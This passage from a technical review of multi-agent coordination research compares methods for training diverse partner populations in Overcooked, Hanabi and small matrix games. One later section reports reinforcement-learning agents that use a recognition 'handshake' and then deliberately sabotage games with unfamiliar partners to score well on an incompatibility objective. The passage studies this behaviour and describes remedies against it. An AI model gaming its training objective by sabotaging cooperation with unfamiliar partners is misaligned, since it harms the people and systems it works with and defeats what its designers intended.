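In a test with other trained agents, this mixture had the highest average score on four of the five layouts. Its lead was large in Counter Circuit (106 points to the next best method's 77) but negligible in Cramped Room (213 to 210). *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred the COLE agent to its competitors in a follow-up with 130 participants. Other methods go further and train partners to be incompatible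 with each other.

### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

In their 2025 paper on OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues tested whether clashing conventions cause the poor cross-play in Overcooked. They found that much of it occurs because the agents play badly in situations they never saw in training.

The first example of the difference is a variation on the cat-and-dog game. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, one for "cat" and one for "dog", and the right one lights up automatically when she presses it. Bob can therefore identify the animal whichever button Alice chooses, so they need no convention. Even so, Bobs trained in self-play failed with unfamiliar Alices, because they had only learned what the bulbs for their own partner's favourite button meant. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect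 score with every partner.

To test the kitchens, Gessler and colleagues trained ten policies in ordinary self-play and another ten with a method they call state augmentation. The second group trained in ten rounds. At the start of each round, the policies played in every possible pairing, and the researchers saved every tenth state from these games. Each policy then continued to train with itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state. Different policies never trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention that way. Both groups had the same amount of training.

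| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Augmented training: self-play | Augmented training: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

On the first two layouts, self-play and cross-play scores barely differed. In Forced Coordination, the extra states reduced the difference from 61 points to 8. In Counter Circuit, they reduced it from 104 to 44, and no pairing failed completely any more.

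Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of possible states causes most of the gap. This is less clear for Coordination Ring, because the gap only fell from 118 points to 71. Part of the remaining gap comes from better self-play, since some augmented agents found faster routines and scored around 300 with their own partners. Cross-play scores also more than doubled and came close to the self-play score under ordinary training. But the largest remaining gaps are in the two layouts where cooks can move either clockwise or anticlockwise, so rival conventions may still account for some of them.

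State augmentation helps diagnose the problem, but it is not a fair method for preparing agents to play with unfamiliar partners. The saved states come from games among the same ten policies that are later tested together, so each policy has already practised in situations that its future partners helped create.

The two explanations also overlap. The saved states from Coordination Ring probably include some where two cooks stand face to face. A policy that starts training from those states has to learn to get out of the standoff, for example by turning around. It may still prefer to walk clockwise, but it now loses a few steps instead of most of the game when it meets an anticlockwise walker. Under the definition of Sriraman and colleagues, two such policies could belong to the same convention, because they lose so little when mixed. The cooks can recover this way because they can see each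 other and the whole kitchen.

### Kitchens that require coordination

OvercookedV2 is a new version of the game in which better coverage of states should not be enough. Each cook sees only the area nearby. The game picks a recipe at random and shows it on an indicator that only one cook may be able to see. A correct delivery still earns 20 points, but a wrong one can lose 20.

If every game started the same way and nothing was random, the hidden information wouldn't matter, because a team could memorise a sequence of actions and ignore what it saw. With a random recipe, one cook has to find out what the other knows. Starting positions can also be random.

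Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of kitchen, each with a simple and a more complex layout:

- In **Grounded Coordination**, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other, at a cost. Signalling with an ingredient on a counter is free but requires a convention. This is the cat-and-dog game in kitchen form.
- In **Test-Time Protocol Formation**, there is no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to work out a code during the game.
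- In **Demo Cook**, there is neither a button nor feedback. One cook can show the other what to make by putting the right ingredients in a pot.

Agents trained in ordinary self-play scored at least 145 with their own partners in the five layouts for which the paper gives a figure. These are the average cross-play scores for the four methods tested:

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
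|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

State augmentation helps a lot in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, but it no longer solves the problem. Recordings of the games show that it falls short because self-play agents had learned private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, these agents stopped working or kept delivering the wrong soup.

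Other-Play, which here swaps the ingredients' labels, usually improved on self-play, but its agents still scored far lower than they did with their own partners. Fictitious Co-Play was the only method with a positive average everywhere, but that average never exceeded 46. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and think a larger one might do better.

They expect off-belief learning to succeed in Grounded Coordination, where an agent can learn to press the button, but they did not test it. They expect it to struggle with Test-Time Protocol Formation, where no action reveals the recipe and any fixed code is arbitrary. There, an agent has to build a new code with each partner, and none of the tested methods can do this reliably.

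### Rereading the earlier scores

A higher score in the original Overcooked is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle rival conventions. The gains from Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy populations and COLE could come largely from seeing more of the kitchen's possible states. The benefit of early versions in Fictitious Co-Play fits this explanation well. Behaviour can be more informative than scores. Zhao and colleagues, for example, observed that their agent could follow both routines, delivering soup in either direction around the ring depending on where the person stood, while earlier agents had learned only one direction.

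The results with people remain useful because people also create unfamiliar situations. When a person put plates on several counters, the agents from Carroll and colleagues' study sometimes stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion. Gessler and colleagues saw such failures even in Cramped Room, a kitchen that allows few rival conventions and where their own self-play agents had almost no cross-play gap. As in Hanabi, good cross-play between training runs does not guarantee success with a person. Training in many kitchens might also help, as Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019, because it would expose agents to more situations.

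## Blind Bandits and meeting-point games: when two strategies count as different

A partner population is most useful when its members differ in ways that matter to a teammate. The entropy bonus that Zhao and colleagues used in Overcooked does not ensure this, because an action can be rare without affecting the partner. Small games with a known list of solutions are useful for developing a better measure, because researchers can check which solutions a population contains.

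### Differences that a partner would not notice

Many measures of diversity compare behaviour. Sarkar and colleagues describe two of them. One, trajectory diversity, compares whole games. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one game. If P₁(τ) and P₂(τ) are the probabilities of a trajectory under two policies, and M(τ) is the average of the two, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

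½ Σ P₁(τ) log(P₁(τ)/M(τ)) + ½ Σ P₂(τ) log(P₂(τ)/M(τ)).

It equals 0 if the two policies are equally likely to produce each trajectory. It reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), if they have no trajectory in common.

The other measure, from a method called ADAP, compares action probabilities in one state at a time. For each state s it calculates the divergence

KL = Σ π₁(a | s) log(π₁(a | s)/π₂(a | s))

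and charges the population a penalty of e^(−KL), averaged over states and pairs of policies. Identical policies incur the full penalty of 1. If one cook turns left 90% of the time and another 10%, KL is about 1.76 and the penalty for that state falls to 0.17.

Neither formula contains the game's reward. Two teams of cooks that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes have no trajectory in common, so their trajectory diversity is 0.69. Two teams whose cooks collide whenever the teams swap members also score 0.69. A population trained on this measure can therefore contain many walking routes but only one way of sharing the work.

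### What a new policy adds

Sarkar and colleagues start from what the population is for. Let D be the population. Its coverage score is

S(D) = average over test partners π of [max over π* in D of J(π*, π)],

so each test partner counts at the score it gets with whichever member of the population suits it best.

Now add a policy πₙ. The score for a test partner rises if πₙ does better with that partner than every existing member does, and otherwise stays the same. No partner's score can fall, so the total gain is at least as large as the gain from test partners who themselves follow πₙ. If these appear with probability p(πₙ), then

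gain ≥ p(πₙ) × [J(πₙ, πₙ) − max over π* in D of J(πₙ, π*)].

The bracket is the new policy's self-play score minus its highest cross-play score with any existing member of the population. In the invented driving matrix introduced earlier, suppose the population contains only A. Adding B, which keeps to the same side, gives a bracket of 97 − 95 = 2, while adding C gives 96 − 12 = 84. In the cooking example, the bracket is zero for a new cook who differs from an existing one only in the route taken.

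Designers rarely know p(πₙ), the chance that anyone will play like the new policy, so in practice they leave it out. A bizarre policy then counts as much as one that people would really follow, and so does a policy that sabotages the game when paired with an unfamiliar partner.

### LIPO and the four landmarks

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, use nearly the same quantity as a training objective. Their method, LIPO, trains a team A to maximise

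J(A, A) − λ J(A, B),

where J(A, B) is the return when a player from A joins a player from another team, B. The weight λ sets how much incompatibility counts. In a larger population, B is the team with which A currently scores highest.

Charakorn and colleagues prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar. Suppose two policies are so alike that, in any situation, they could be made to choose the same action except with probability ε. Over a game of T steps, replacing one with the other changes the course of play with probability at most Tε, so the expected return changes by at most Tε times the difference between the best and worst possible returns. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps, the bound is 1% of that difference. A big drop in cross-play therefore proves that the policies behave differently somewhere. Policies that behave differently can still work well together, as the walking routes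 show, so low cross-play is more informative than high cross-play.

In Point Mass Rendezvous, two agents move around a plane and earn a reward by meeting at one of four landmarks. Ordinary self-play leaves the choice of landmark to chance. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained five populations of four self-play policies on a version of this game. The populations covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, close to the 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.7 expected if each policy picked a landmark at random. In one population, all four policies chose the same landmark.

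With a population of four, LIPO found all four landmarks. Charakorn and colleagues report that it found more solutions than the methods they compared it with in every version of the rendezvous game and of a simple payoff-table game. It was also better at finding solutions with lower rewards than the best one, which matter because a future partner may be using one of them.

Some compatible differences are also useful, since a generalist agent may need to recognise the same plan when a partner carries it out differently. LIPO can therefore include a small bonus, similar to Any-Play's, for behaviour that reveals a hidden random number. The bonus made the agents' paths to each landmark more varied.

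LIPO also produced varied partners in a version of Overcooked with several recipes, but some had the same or overlapping preferences. The project page by Charakorn and colleagues lists the preferences of eight teams from a single run. Two teams preferred tomato and carrot salad, and two preferred chopped lettuce. The other four each had a different preference: tomato and lettuce salad, chopped onion, either chopped lettuce or chopped tomato, and any recipe with a single ingredient. Despite this overlap, generalist agents trained with LIPO populations were more robust than those trained with the alternatives.

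Charakorn and colleagues warn that LIPO gives an agent an incentive to work against anyone who behaves differently from itself, so the agent may refuse to go along with what a person wants. They intend such agents as training partners for a more adaptable agent.

### Blind Bandits

Sarkar and colleagues designed the game Blind Bandits to separate the two kinds of measure. Two players each make k choices between left (L) and right (R), and neither sees the other's choices. There are two ways to earn a reward. With k = 3 they are:

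| Solution | Player 1 | Player 2 | Chance under random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | L, any, any | any, any, L | 1/4 |
| Rare | R, L, L | L, L, R | 1/64 |

Suppose the easy solution gives a reward of 1, the rare one gives 2, and every other outcome gives 0. While player 2 is still choosing at random, player 1 gets an average reward of ½ by starting with L. Starting with R leads to the rare solution only if the other five choices are all correct, so its average reward is 2 × 1/32 = 1/16. Self-play therefore settles on the easy solution despite its lower reward.

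A behaviour-based measure does not help, because the easy solution leaves four choices free, which can be made in 16 ways. Two teams that make opposite choices look very different, yet player 1 from either team succeeds with player 2 from the other. When Sarkar and colleagues trained pairs of policies with ADAP's penalty from ten random starts, both policies almost always chose the easy solution. A stronger penalty only sometimes led to the rare solution, and it made training less stable.

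After a first policy has learned the easy solution, a second policy trains with a cross-play weight of 1. If the second policy also learns the easy solution, it scores 1 with itself and 1 with the first policy, whatever free choices it makes, so its objective is 1 − 1 = 0. If it learns the rare solution, it scores 2 with itself and 0 with the first policy, so its objective is 2 − 0 = 2.

The rare solution would score higher even if its reward were only 0.1. With a weight of ½, however, the easy solution would still be worth ½, more than the rare one. The penalty also works from the beginning of training. If J(A, B) averages over the two ways of mixing the teams, player 1's opening L is worth ½ − ½ = 0 with a random teammate, while an opening R is still worth 1/16.

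In the experiments, the second policy consistently found the rare solution. Blind Bandits is a favourable case, though, because the players can't observe each other, so they can't recognise an unfamiliar partner and sabotage the game.

### Partners that are only slightly incompatible

In Blind Bandits, mixing the two solutions gives no reward. In other games, mismatched strategies still score fairly well together, so a method that tells strategies apart by how poorly they score together may miss a partner that an agent needs to know about.

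Best-response diversity, which Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, looks at the reply that each teammate calls for. Every teammate in the population trains with its own intended partner. Let J(i, j) be the return when the intended partner of teammate i plays with teammate j. The measure adds up the returns J(i, i) and then adds, for every i and every other j,

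α × [2J(i, i) − J(i, j) − J(j, i)].

The diversity measure is high when each teammate does well with its intended partner and badly with the other teammates' partners. Agents trained with populations built using this measure cooperated better with unfamiliar, near-optimal teammates than agents trained with populations based on differences in behaviour.

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, argue that both this measure and LIPO have the wrong target. They call a set of policies a coverage set if it contains a best response to every possible teammate. In a minimum coverage set, removing any policy leaves some teammate without a best response. In the driving game, "keep left" and "keep right" form such a set. An agent that can follow every policy in the set and tell which one its partner requires gets the best possible result with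 any partner. The training population should therefore include at least one teammate for each policy in the set.

Their counterexample is Weighted Cooperative Reaching, in which two agents each walk to one of four corners and receive these rewards:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best reply to a teammate who goes to C is to go to C as well, for 8 points instead of 6, and the same is true of D. All four corners therefore belong in the population. Now compare that population with one that has two policies for A, two for B and none for C or D:

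| | A, B, C, D | A, A, B, B |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-play | 36 | 40 |
| Total cross-play | 48 | 40 |
| LIPO with cross-play added up over all partners | 36 − 48α | 40 − 40α |
| LIPO with only the most compatible partner | 36 − 24α | 40 − 40α |
| Best-response diversity | 36 + 120α | 40 + 160α |

The weight α plays the role of λ. Rahman and colleagues calculate the version of LIPO that sums cross-play over all partners. In this version, the population with the duplicates has higher self-play and lower cross-play than the complete population, so no positive α favours the complete one. The same is true of best-response diversity.

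But Charakorn and colleagues define LIPO using only the most compatible partner, which gives the complete population the higher total whenever α is above ¼. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because each policy in LIPO improves its own objective, not the total. A second policy for corner A gets 10 − 10α and a policy for corner C gets 8 − 6α, so a policy gains by moving from A to C only if α is above ½.

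The coverage bound of Sarkar and colleagues, which has a weight of 1, correctly favors adding C over another A once the population contains A and B. Adding C gives 8 − 6 = 2, while adding another A gives 10 − 10 = 0. But Rahman and colleagues found that high weights produced LIPO policies that did badly even with their intended partners. After tuning, they used a weight of 0.25 for this game, and LIPO did not find all four corners.

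Missing C and D lowers the coverage score moderately here. If test partners choose among the four corners equally often, the complete population scores 9 and the population with duplicates scores 8.

Rahman and colleagues' remedy, L-BRDiv, replaces the penalty with a requirement. It maximises total self-play on the condition that, for every i and every other j,

J(j, i) + τ ≤ J(i, i) and J(i, j) + τ ≤ J(i, i),

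where τ is a small margin. Each teammate must do better with its intended partner than with anyone else's, but it gains nothing by making the difference larger. With τ = 0.5, corner C passes because 6 + 0.5 is less than 8. A second policy for corner A fails because 10 + 0.5 is more than 10.

The program enforces each condition with its own weight, which rises while the policies violate the condition and falls back towards zero once they meet it. Designers no longer have to find a single α that suits every pair, but they still have to choose τ, and the researchers used a different τ in each game.

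L-BRDiv was the only method to find all four corners in Weighted Cooperative Reaching. In a food-gathering game where two agents can collect three items in six different orders, it found five of the orders in three runs and four in the remaining run, more than any other method. Agents trained with its populations scored significantly higher with unfamiliar partners in three of the four games tested. The exception was a version of the corner game in which every mismatch gives zero reward. All the methods found all four corners in that version, and best-response diversity did slightly better than L-BRDiv. The test partners were simple hand-written programs, such as one that always walks to the nearest corner.

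### The cost of comparing every pair

Measuring compatibility takes a lot of computation because the policies have to play each other. Eight policies form 28 pairs, and 32 form 496. With m agents in the population, LIPO needs m batches of games for each training update, and Sarkar and colleagues' CoMeDi needs m + 1.

Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, cut this to one batch, however large the population. They train a world model, a network that predicts the next state and the reward from both players' actions. The agents then practise mostly in games that the network simulates. In the Cramped Room layout of Overcooked, training the world model along with the first agent took 20 million steps of real play, and each later agent took 2 million.

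The populations looked more diverse than those of the older methods. Across the five standard kitchens, agents delivered an average of 12.4 dishes with their own partners and 0.4 with other members of the population. The figures were 9.0 and 1.3 for LIPO, and 9.4 and 2.8 for CoMeDi.

In Cramped Room, though, this diversity is doubtful. The new method's agents delivered only 0.4 dishes together, while Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents worked together with almost no trouble. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) concludes that this kitchen has very little genuine diversity and that agents score badly together only if training rewards sabotage.

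The wider gap between self-play and cross-play also helped the generalist agents trained with these populations only a little. With unfamiliar partners from all three methods, they averaged 5.8 dishes, compared with 5.7 for generalists trained on LIPO populations and 5.1 for those trained on CoMeDi populations. The three generalists also had similar scores when Loo and colleagues had 40 people play with them. The new generalist's score depended less than the others' on how much a person liked to move around or plate soup, but more on how often the person picked up onions.

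The main benefit is therefore that training takes fewer resources, but this does not extend to every method. A world model worked about as well as real play for Fictitious Co-Play, but it reduced the average score of maximum-entropy generalists from 6.3 dishes to 3.4. Loo and colleagues suspect that small prediction errors add up when the network has to estimate the entropy bonus as well as the reward. They also note that a world model may steer agents towards situations it already predicts well, which could limit the variety of the population.

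### Describing the differences in words

PopGen, the method of Teiletche and colleagues, compares descriptions of policies instead of the policies themselves. A language model writes many short descriptions of how someone might play, for example as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot. It then keeps the most realistic, relevant and specific ones. To measure diversity, the researchers convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and average the distances between the lists.

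Next, the language model turns each description into a short program that plays the game. Another model checks in sample games whether the program behaves as described. If too few games match, a third model suggests changes and the process repeats. On average, the finished programs matched their descriptions in 66% of sample games. The figure was 43% when the language model instead wrote a reward function and an agent learned from it.

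Teiletche and colleagues trained generalist agents with populations of four such programs and tested them in four games, including the rendezvous game and Overcooked. For each game they wrote four scripted test partners without using a language model, and they never showed these partners to one. The PopGen agents had the highest average score in every game and did best, or tied for best, with 14 of the 16 partners. In the rendezvous game and Overcooked, however, their lead over CoMeDi was small compared with the variation between runs.

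In Overcooked, the agent changed jobs to suit its partner. With a partner who only filled and started the pot, it fetched 10.6 dishes and loaded 0.2 onions per game. With a partner who only served soup, it fetched 0.4 dishes and loaded 5.2 onions. Agents trained with self-play populations almost never loaded onions, because their training partners had nearly always loaded them.

That comparison makes PopGen look somewhat better than it is. The self-play partners spent 80% of their recorded actions fetching onions and putting them in the pot, and almost none serving soup, so they were unskilled as well as similar to one another. The Fictitious Co-Play population came from only four training runs, whereas Strouse and colleagues had used 32.

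Variety in the descriptions seemed to help. With one or two distinct programs in the training population, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the score with the most difficult partner rose to up to 39 points. The gains in average score levelled off after four programs.

Two strategies can have different descriptions, or follow different walking routes, and still be compatible. For example, a cook who only fills pots works very well with one who only serves soup. A population still needs both, because the agent in training must respond differently to each. Self-play would be unlikely to produce either, since two copies of the pot-filler would never deliver a dish.

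Teiletche and colleagues tested their agents only with scripted partners and say a study with people is still necessary. The plausible ways of playing that a language model generates could leave out habits that real players have.

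## Policies that fake incompatibility by sabotaging the game

LIPO and similar methods reward a policy for scoring badly with the rest of its population, because a low cross-play score should mean that it follows a different convention. But a policy can also get a low score by playing badly on purpose. To do this without hurting its self-play score, it has to recognize the partner it trained with, and researchers call a sequence of actions that lets it do so a handshake.

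In an Overcooked example from Sarkar and colleagues, a cook starts the game by putting a plate in an odd place. Its training partner picks up the plate, and the two then work normally. An unfamiliar partner ignores the plate and keeps fetching onions. When the first cook sees that the plate hasn't moved, it can ruin the game, for instance by doing nothing until time runs out.

The handshake takes a few steps in self-play, but the team loses nothing to sabotage, because a cook playing with its own partner never sees the untouched plate that would trigger it.

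Suppose a new team has learned the same convention as an existing one. It scores 200 with itself and 195 with the other team, so with a LIPO weight of ½ its objective is 200 − 97.5 = 102.5. If it finds a different convention that scores 60 in cross-play, the objective rises to 200 − 30 = 170. If it instead keeps the old convention, adds a handshake that lowers its own score by 2 points, and sabotages every game with a stranger, the objective rises to 198 − 0 = 198. Training therefore favours sabotage over learning a different convention.

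Such a policy adds little to a partner population. Unless a generalist agent happens to discover the handshake, it loses no matter what it does, so it learns nothing about cooperation from playing with that policy.

### Sabotage in Hanabi

Sabotage is easier to recognise in Hanabi than in most games because the hints sometimes prove that a card cannot be played. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) used this in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* to examine a simple version of LIPO. They trained each policy to score well with itself and badly with one fixed agent. Each policy played three quarters of its games with itself and one quarter with the fixed agent, and they reversed the sign of the rewards in the games with that agent.

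They used four agents to avoid and trained three policies against each:

- **Rank Bot**, an Other-Play agent that prefers hints about rank
- **Color Bot**, which extra rewards had taught to prefer hints about colour
- **Clone Bot**, which imitates recorded human games
- an agent trained with off-belief learning

The new policies scored almost 24 in self-play and zero with the agents they had been trained to be incompatible with. They reached zero by sabotaging games, playing on average between 1.1 and 2.4 cards per game that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. Agents trained with off-belief learning do this about 0.06 times per game in self-play, through mistakes or risky bets. The new policies were also responsible for 2.67 of the three lives lost per game.

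The lowest count, 1.14, came from games with Color Bot and probably understates the sabotage. A colour hint does not immediately show that a card is unplayable. The policies in those games played cards they had no hints about, which is a terrible move but doesn't always meet the strict definition.

The policies also sabotaged games with other agents, about 1.6 times per game. They had apparently learned to recognise their own partner and sabotage the game with anyone else. Cui and colleagues tested one policy of each kind with the four original agents and with each other. The team scored below 2 points in 19 of the 22 pairings and between 8 and 10 in the other three.

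### ADVERSITY: a partner that can change at every move

Cui and colleagues propose a method called ADVERSITY, in which a policy cannot tell whom it is playing with when it chooses an action. It builds on off-belief learning, which already trains on imagined versions of the hidden cards. The new policy plays a game with itself, and at each move the program does the following:

1. The active player chooses an action.
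2. The program draws an imagined partner. With probability λ this is the agent to avoid, and otherwise it is the new policy itself.
3. The program reinterprets the past to fit that partner. If it drew the agent to avoid, it picks hidden cards that would be likely if that agent had taken all the earlier actions. If it drew the new policy, it uses the previous level of training for this, as in off-belief learning.
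4. It applies the chosen action to the imagined game, lets the imagined partner reply, and adds up the rewards from both moves. If the partner is the agent to avoid, it reverses their sign.
5. It adds an estimate of what the rest of the game is worth and trains the policy on the total. The original game then continues with its original cards.

This discourages sabotage because an action gains from the reversed rewards only if it works much better with one partner than with the other. If an action's immediate reward is u with the policy's own partner and v with the agent to avoid, then with λ = ¼ and ignoring later rewards, its value in training is ¾u − ¼v. Playing an unplayable card loses a life with either partner, so u = v = −1 and the value is −¾ + ¼ = −½. A hint that the policy's own partner understands and the other agent misreads has u = 1 and v = −1, so its value is ¾ + ¼ = 1.

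Training proceeds in levels, as in off-belief learning. Cui and colleagues trained seven levels, starting with λ = 0.25 and lowering it by 0.08 per level until it reached zero. The last levels are therefore ordinary off-belief learning, but they inherit conventions that developed while the policy was still avoiding the other agent.

The table compares ADVERSITY with the simple training described above. All the scores are averages over three runs:

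| Agent to avoid | Sabotages per game: simple training | Sabotages per game: ADVERSITY | Separate runs together: simple training | Separate runs together: ADVERSITY | ADVERSITY with the agent to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 2.36 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 24.09 | 1.94 |
| Color Bot | 1.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 10.93 | 2.98 |
| Clone Bot | 2.17 | 0.05 | 6.22 | 21.38 | 7.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 2.04 | 0.09 | 3.39 | 8.33 | 9.07 |

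The ADVERSITY policies scored about 24 in self-play, so their good behaviour did not make them weaker players. With unsuitable partners, they were responsible for about half of the lives lost, as we would expect if both players were trying to play well but misunderstood each other.

Policies trained to avoid Rank Bot also learned sensible conventions, consistently using colour hints to point out playable cards. One of them scored only 2.2 with Rank Bot but 19.8 with Color Bot, which it had never trained with. A policy that sabotages every unfamiliar partner would have scored poorly with both.

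The method is less reliable when the agent to avoid is Color Bot or the off-belief learning agent, because separate runs learned different alternatives. Of the three policies trained to avoid Color Bot, two scored 21 together, but the third scored 9 with one of them and 3 with the other. The policies trained to avoid the off-belief learning agent scored 2, 9 and 14 in their three pairings. One of them also scored 20 with the agent it was supposed to avoid, so ADVERSITY didn't produce an incompatible policy in that run.

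Cui and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the amount of computation it needs. Each new policy needs a whole hierarchy of levels, and each level has a second network that estimates the hidden cards. They ran 6,400 games in parallel to train a single policy, and trained the hierarchy in two batches because they lacked the hardware to do it in one. A large population would require repeating all this for every member.

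### Mixed-play: changing partners without notice

Reinterpreting the past works only if some information is hidden. In the original Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen. If the partner would have picked up a plate in self-play, but the plate is still where the first cook left it, no reinterpretation of the past can make the situation consistent with self-play.

CoMeDi, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, instead makes such situations part of the policy's training with its own partner. It trains policies one at a time. Let π be the new policy and π\* the earlier one that it currently scores highest with. In addition to ordinary self-play and cross-play, π trains in "mixed-play", which works like this:

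1. The program picks a random time step.
2. Until then, it chooses at random, for each player and each step, whether π or π\* supplies the action. It ignores the rewards from this part of the game.
3. From then on, both players follow π until the end, and the rewards count as in self-play. Nothing tells the players that the change has happened.

A cook that sees the untouched plate can no longer be sure that its partner is a stranger. If it is playing with its own partner, doing nothing for the rest of the game would waste reward.

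Training minimises a loss with three terms:

L(π) = −J(π, π) + α J(π, π\*) − β J_M(π, π\*),

where J_M is the expected return from the second part of mixed-play. The policy therefore tries to score well in self-play and mixed-play and badly in cross-play. The weight α sets how much low cross-play matters, and β sets how much good behaviour in unfamiliar situations matters.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the effect of β in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions. Each turn, both must move one or two positions left or right at the same time. If they land on the same position, they earn 1 point. Otherwise they lose a fifth of a point for each step of distance between them. The game lasts two turns, so a perfect score is 2. If either player steps off the line, the game ends and the team loses 1 point for each turn left, including the current one.

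If the players stand on positions 2 and 3, for example, they can meet at either 1 or 4. Both are equally good, so they need a convention. The researchers wrote one scripted player that breaks such ties to the left and another that breaks them to the right. A first policy, trained in ordinary self-play, scored 1.37 with the right-biased player and 0.38 with the left-biased one. A useful second policy would therefore lean left. These are the results for second policies trained with different values of β:

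| β | Self-play | With the first policy | Games with the first policy where a player stepped off | Perfect games with the first policy | With the left-biased player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% | 1.23 |

The policy with no mixed-play looks the most different from the first policy if we judge by cross-play alone, but that is partly because it stepped off the line, and it also lost some of its self-play score. With β = 0.5, the second policy played perfectly with itself and did best with the left-biased player. With β = 1, it followed exactly the same path as the first policy in 24% of their games, so the incentive to behave well had begun to cancel the incentive to be different.

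Sarkar and colleagues suggest choosing β so that the average mixed-play score is slightly less than half the self-play score. Mixed-play rewards cover about half the game on average, so a score at that level would mean the policy can continue smoothly from almost any position.

Loo and colleagues checked for sabotage in the rendezvous game with four landmarks. They added a boundary and ended the game if an agent crossed it, which gave agents an easy way to fail on purpose. They trained eight agents with each method and found that, on average, 59% of cross-play games ended early for LIPO and 9% for CoMeDi. The first six CoMeDi agents never crossed the boundary, but the seventh did in 17.5% of its games and the eighth in 57%. The later agents may have resorted to sabotage because four landmarks allow only a few truly different conventions.

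Loo and colleagues' variant of mixed-play reduced the average to 1.1%. CoMeDi switches to self-play once per game, while the variant used a simulator to start self-play from every position that came up in cross-play. This left the agents far fewer unfamiliar positions in which they could sabotage the game without being penalized.

### Requiring a sensible response to some partner

ADVERSITY and mixed-play both try to hide whether the partner is a stranger. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cannot solve the whole problem, because sabotage can pay even when there is nothing to recognise. Consider a game in which each player chooses once, at the same time as the other:

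| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The teams (A, C) and (B, E) each score 1 with themselves and 0 when mixed, so they follow two different conventions. If the second player in the first team switches from C to D, the team's own score falls to 0.9, but that player scores −1 with B instead of 0. If cross-play is the average over both ways of mixing the teams, the first team's objective goes from 1 to 0.9 + λ/2. Switching to D raises the objective whenever λ is above 0.2, even though D is worse than C whatever the other player does.

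This is a fair objection to hiding the partner, but it is not quite a test of ADVERSITY, which is for turn-based games. ADVERSITY's last levels also drop the reversed rewards, which are the only reason to choose D.

The paper's remedy is to require each policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. C is a best response to A, and E is a best response to B. D is not a best response to any partner, so the requirement excludes it.

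Checking this rule directly would be difficult, so the method, rational policy gradient, divides the work between two kinds of agent. A "base agent" is one the researchers want to keep. It trains mainly with a partner called a "manipulator" and learns only to maximize its return, so it is never rewarded for failing.

The manipulators optimise the diversity objective instead. Each one calculates how its behaviour will change what its base agent learns next, then adjusts that behaviour so that the base agents score well with themselves and badly with each other. The researchers discard the manipulators after training. A manipulator could lead its base agent to learn C by playing A, or E by playing B, but it cannot make D worth learning.

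Base agents also spend a small part of their training with each other. Otherwise, a manipulator could lower the cross-play score just by keeping its base agent in situations that never arise with the others. In the experiments, giving this training a weight of 5% to 10% worked better for finding different strategies, and 10% to 20% worked better for making agents robust. If the weight is too high, the manipulators lose their influence.

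The paper tests rational policy gradient in a game where two agents collect green and red coins and earn a reward when they bring coins of the same colour. The manipulators led one base agent to prefer green and the other to prefer red. When these two met, each first collected its own colour, then one responded to the mismatch by fetching a matching coin for a partial reward. CoMeDi's cross-play score in the same game fell to zero. In another version, both agents lost 0.1 points for every step that either spent in one corner. CoMeDi agents learned to go there in cross-play, while rational policy gradient agents stayed away.

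The results from the Cramped Room kitchen are even more lopsided:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Low cross-play rewarded, no safeguard | 240 | 1.25 |
| Low cross-play rewarded, with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

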